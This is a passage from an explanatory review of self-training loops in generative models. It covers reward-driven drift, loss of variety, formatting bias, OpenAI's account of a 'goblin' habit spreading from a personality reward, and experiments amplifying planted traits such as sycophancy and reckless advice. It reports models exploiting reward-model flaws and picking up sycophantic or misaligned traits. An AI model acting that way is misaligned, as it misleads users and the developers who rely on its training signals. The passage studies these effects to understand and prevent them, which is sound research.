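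Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the outputs collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward favours no class explicitly, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the proportions of the classes became steadily more unequal. A reward can therefore introduce an unintended bias that can't be seen in any single image.

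Mixing in real data limits the drift. If selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the divergence from the original distribution stays below a fixed bound, however many rounds follow. With K = 4, the bound is 0.41 nats when 10% of the data are selected outputs and 1.39 nats when 20% are. The average of e^r still ends up higher than at the start. In the second image test, a mixture with one-third selected outputs kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward rose and then levelled off.

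### Higher accuracy and less variety

Images of airplanes are an extreme case, because the model was rewarded for producing them. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked for the same trade-off in language models learning to give correct answers. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions, mathematics and programming. In each round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem and the researchers checked them for correctness. They then fine-tuned on the right answers, used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, or alternated between the two methods.

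Accuracy rose with all three methods. On grade-school maths, Mistral-7B improved most with the alternating method, from 61.8% to 72.8%. Accuracy usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

Mistral-7B's answers became less varied over the rounds on three measures: the share of distinct phrases, the difference in meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations in mathematical solutions. All three fell among both right and wrong answers. The decline among right answers is more interesting, since any method that removes mistakes will reduce variety overall. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than fine-tuning did.

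To test performance on unfamiliar tasks, Wu and colleagues trained models on grade-school problems and tested them on competition algebra, which has five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning and the alternating method made the models significantly worse. DPO improved overall accuracy, but the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO achieved its gain by sacrificing performance on harder problems.

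That conclusion doesn't follow from the gap alone. The paper defines the gap as the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems, divided by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on the easiest problems and from 20% to 21% on the hardest, the gap grows from 67% to 70%, although the model has improved on both. Wu and colleagues also suggest that lost variety may cause the poorer generalisation, but they did not test this by preserving variety and repeating the experiment.

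Later work suggests that loss of variety is common but not inevitable. Pass@k fell for large k in Song's self-judged loops and in the RLVR runs that Yue and colleagues examined, but Bangera and Gupta saw a slight rise. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues attribute collapse in diversity to unreliable evaluators. However, variety also fell in the loop studied by Wu and colleagues, which checked answers against known solutions. This suggests that a reliable evaluator is not enough to preserve variety, since a correct answer earns the same reward however often the model has already given it.

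### Habits that spread

Rewards for style are a more direct cause of drift. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a Llama 3 model trained with online iterative DPO became biased towards formatting such as lists and emojis faster than one trained offline. After one iteration on 20,000 pairs, it was about as biased as the offline model was after 60,000. Fresh outputs helped it find what the reward model scored highly, including features that did not deserve high scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes similar growth in length, bold text and paragraph breaks after DPO with an ordinary reward model. Correcting the reward model's biases largely prevented this growth.

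OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept growing with later models. The company traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

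Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained two-thirds of all mentions of goblins. By our calculation, goblins came up about 78 times as often per response as they did elsewhere. But during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unexpected raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It thinks training on such outputs reinforced the model's habit of mentioning them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

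OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The account does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the reused outputs, so it is unclear whether copying alone would have made the habit grow.

### Seven traits and three training methods

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested that question directly. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They deliberately gave models one of seven traits:

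- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares
- misalignment, in the form of reckless advice

The researchers first trained a seed model on a small set of examples of the trait. In each later cycle, they trained a new model on the previous model's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions for the strength of the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

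In each cycle, a fresh copy of the initial model was fine-tuned on the previous model's chat answers to requests for advice. Traits mostly persisted or faded. The "lucky" trait grew in a run with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. With more data, the "bliss" trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

The few cases of growth were hard to reproduce. When the researchers kept the same seed model and changed only the later randomness, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, and most of those involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in one of 170.

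**Copying documents.** Here the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how model-written text enters pre-training data. The researchers tested three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth in both copying methods usually came with a loss of coherence, and one "lucky" model eventually wrote almost nothing but emojis.

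In continued DPO, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference. The researchers tested four traits on one 4-billion-parameter model. "Lucky" and "bliss" grew strongly over a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Answers stayed fairly coherent, but their sentences became much shorter.

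Roe and colleagues found that the branching factor, a measure of variety that roughly counts the plausible next tokens at each step, initially rose as the trait grew. It dropped sharply only in the three runs where coherence also broke down. A check for repetitive outputs would therefore have missed the trait in its early stages.

Amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Continuing from the latest model is not enough to cause growth, since continued training on documents produced no clear case of it. The combination of continued training and a preference for the newest outputs seems to matter.

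This preference rule is artificial because it prefers the latest model's answer whatever it contains. The seed model differs from the initial model mainly in having the trait, so the rule in effect rewards the trait in every cycle. Real judges would probably eventually reject mystical answers to practical questions. SPIN uses the opposite rule. It always prefers the demonstration, so its target stays fixed instead of moving with the model.

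The exact minimum of the DPO loss shows what this does. If s is the model from which a cycle starts, π_t the latest model and π₀ the initial one, then

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ s(y | x) · [π_t(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]^(1/β)

Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 20% of the seed model's. The table uses β = 2, a much stronger constraint than Roe and colleagues set, to imitate short training.

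| Cycles after seeding | Continue from the latest model | Restart from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 63% | 11% |
| 4 | 87% | 10% |

With β below 1, the formula predicts growth even after restarts. Roe and colleagues used values from 0.025 to 0.4, so exact training would have amplified the traits with or without restarts. We suspect restarting worked because most cycles were short, with a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs. The exception with a large dataset fits this explanation, but confirming it would take longer runs.

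The copying results could still be consistent with a theory by Ren and colleagues, who proved that repeated self-training amplifies a model's existing biases if the model learns roughly as a Bayesian would. Roe and colleagues added traits that the initial models mostly lacked. A fresh copy trained on only a few examples should drift back towards its own tendencies, so a planted trait should fade, while biases that the initial model already has could still grow. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that training on 50,000 passages per generation slowed the amplification of such biases but did not eliminate it.

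We therefore think the study is good evidence that copying does not usually strengthen a planted trait in small-scale fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about frontier training, which uses far more data and mixes many methods. The study also used 12 questions per trait and a single automatic judge, which makes small changes hard to detect.

### What each remedy gives up

**Restarting** means repeating the policy's training in every round, and the benefit justified the extra training in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. But restarting resets only the weights, so if developers reuse old outputs as training data, a new model can still learn the old habits from them, as the goblins in GPT-5.5's data illustrate.

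**Mixing in human data** protects rare outputs and variety but gives up part of the improvement. Suppose 10% of human answers and 10% of the model's initial answers are good, and a judge always picks a good answer from four samples if there is one. The table shows where repeated training settles.

| Share of selected outputs in the training data | Good answers in the long run |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
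| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

The human data pull the model back towards the average demonstrator, so this remedy partly restores the data ceiling. Better demonstrations would reduce this drawback. Human data also give only limited protection against bad judges. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data did not protect an image model when some of the people choosing its outputs were trying to mislead it.

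Checking the model's outputs may sometimes reduce the need for human data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, a verified subset of synthetic data can outperform even the full human-written dataset in some settings. This result concerns performance and doesn't show that the verified data keep rare outputs.

**Rewarding variety** gives up some quality, because a simple bonus for unpredictability favors bad answers as well as different good ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a brief message scoring 1.1, a friendly one scoring 1.0 and a useless one scoring 0. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes them 73%, 27% and almost 0% of the time. Adding an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.2 changes this to 57%, 41% and 1.5%. For a real model, far more of the possible messages are useless than good, so the loss of quality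 could be much larger. Rewarding variety only among answers that pass a check would avoid much of this problem, but the check must be reliable. Ferbach, Wu and Roe did not test either kind of bonus, so the size of the trade-off in language models remains uncertain.

Stopping early gives up the gains from later rounds. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, those gains were small after the fourth or fifth round, so stopping there would have lost little accuracy. But the model's outputs had been getting less varied since the early rounds, and stopping does not restore the lost variety. A developer who wants to preserve variety has to measure it from the first round and decide how much to give up for accuracy. Keeping earlier checkpoints lets the developer go back if that decision turns out to be wrong.
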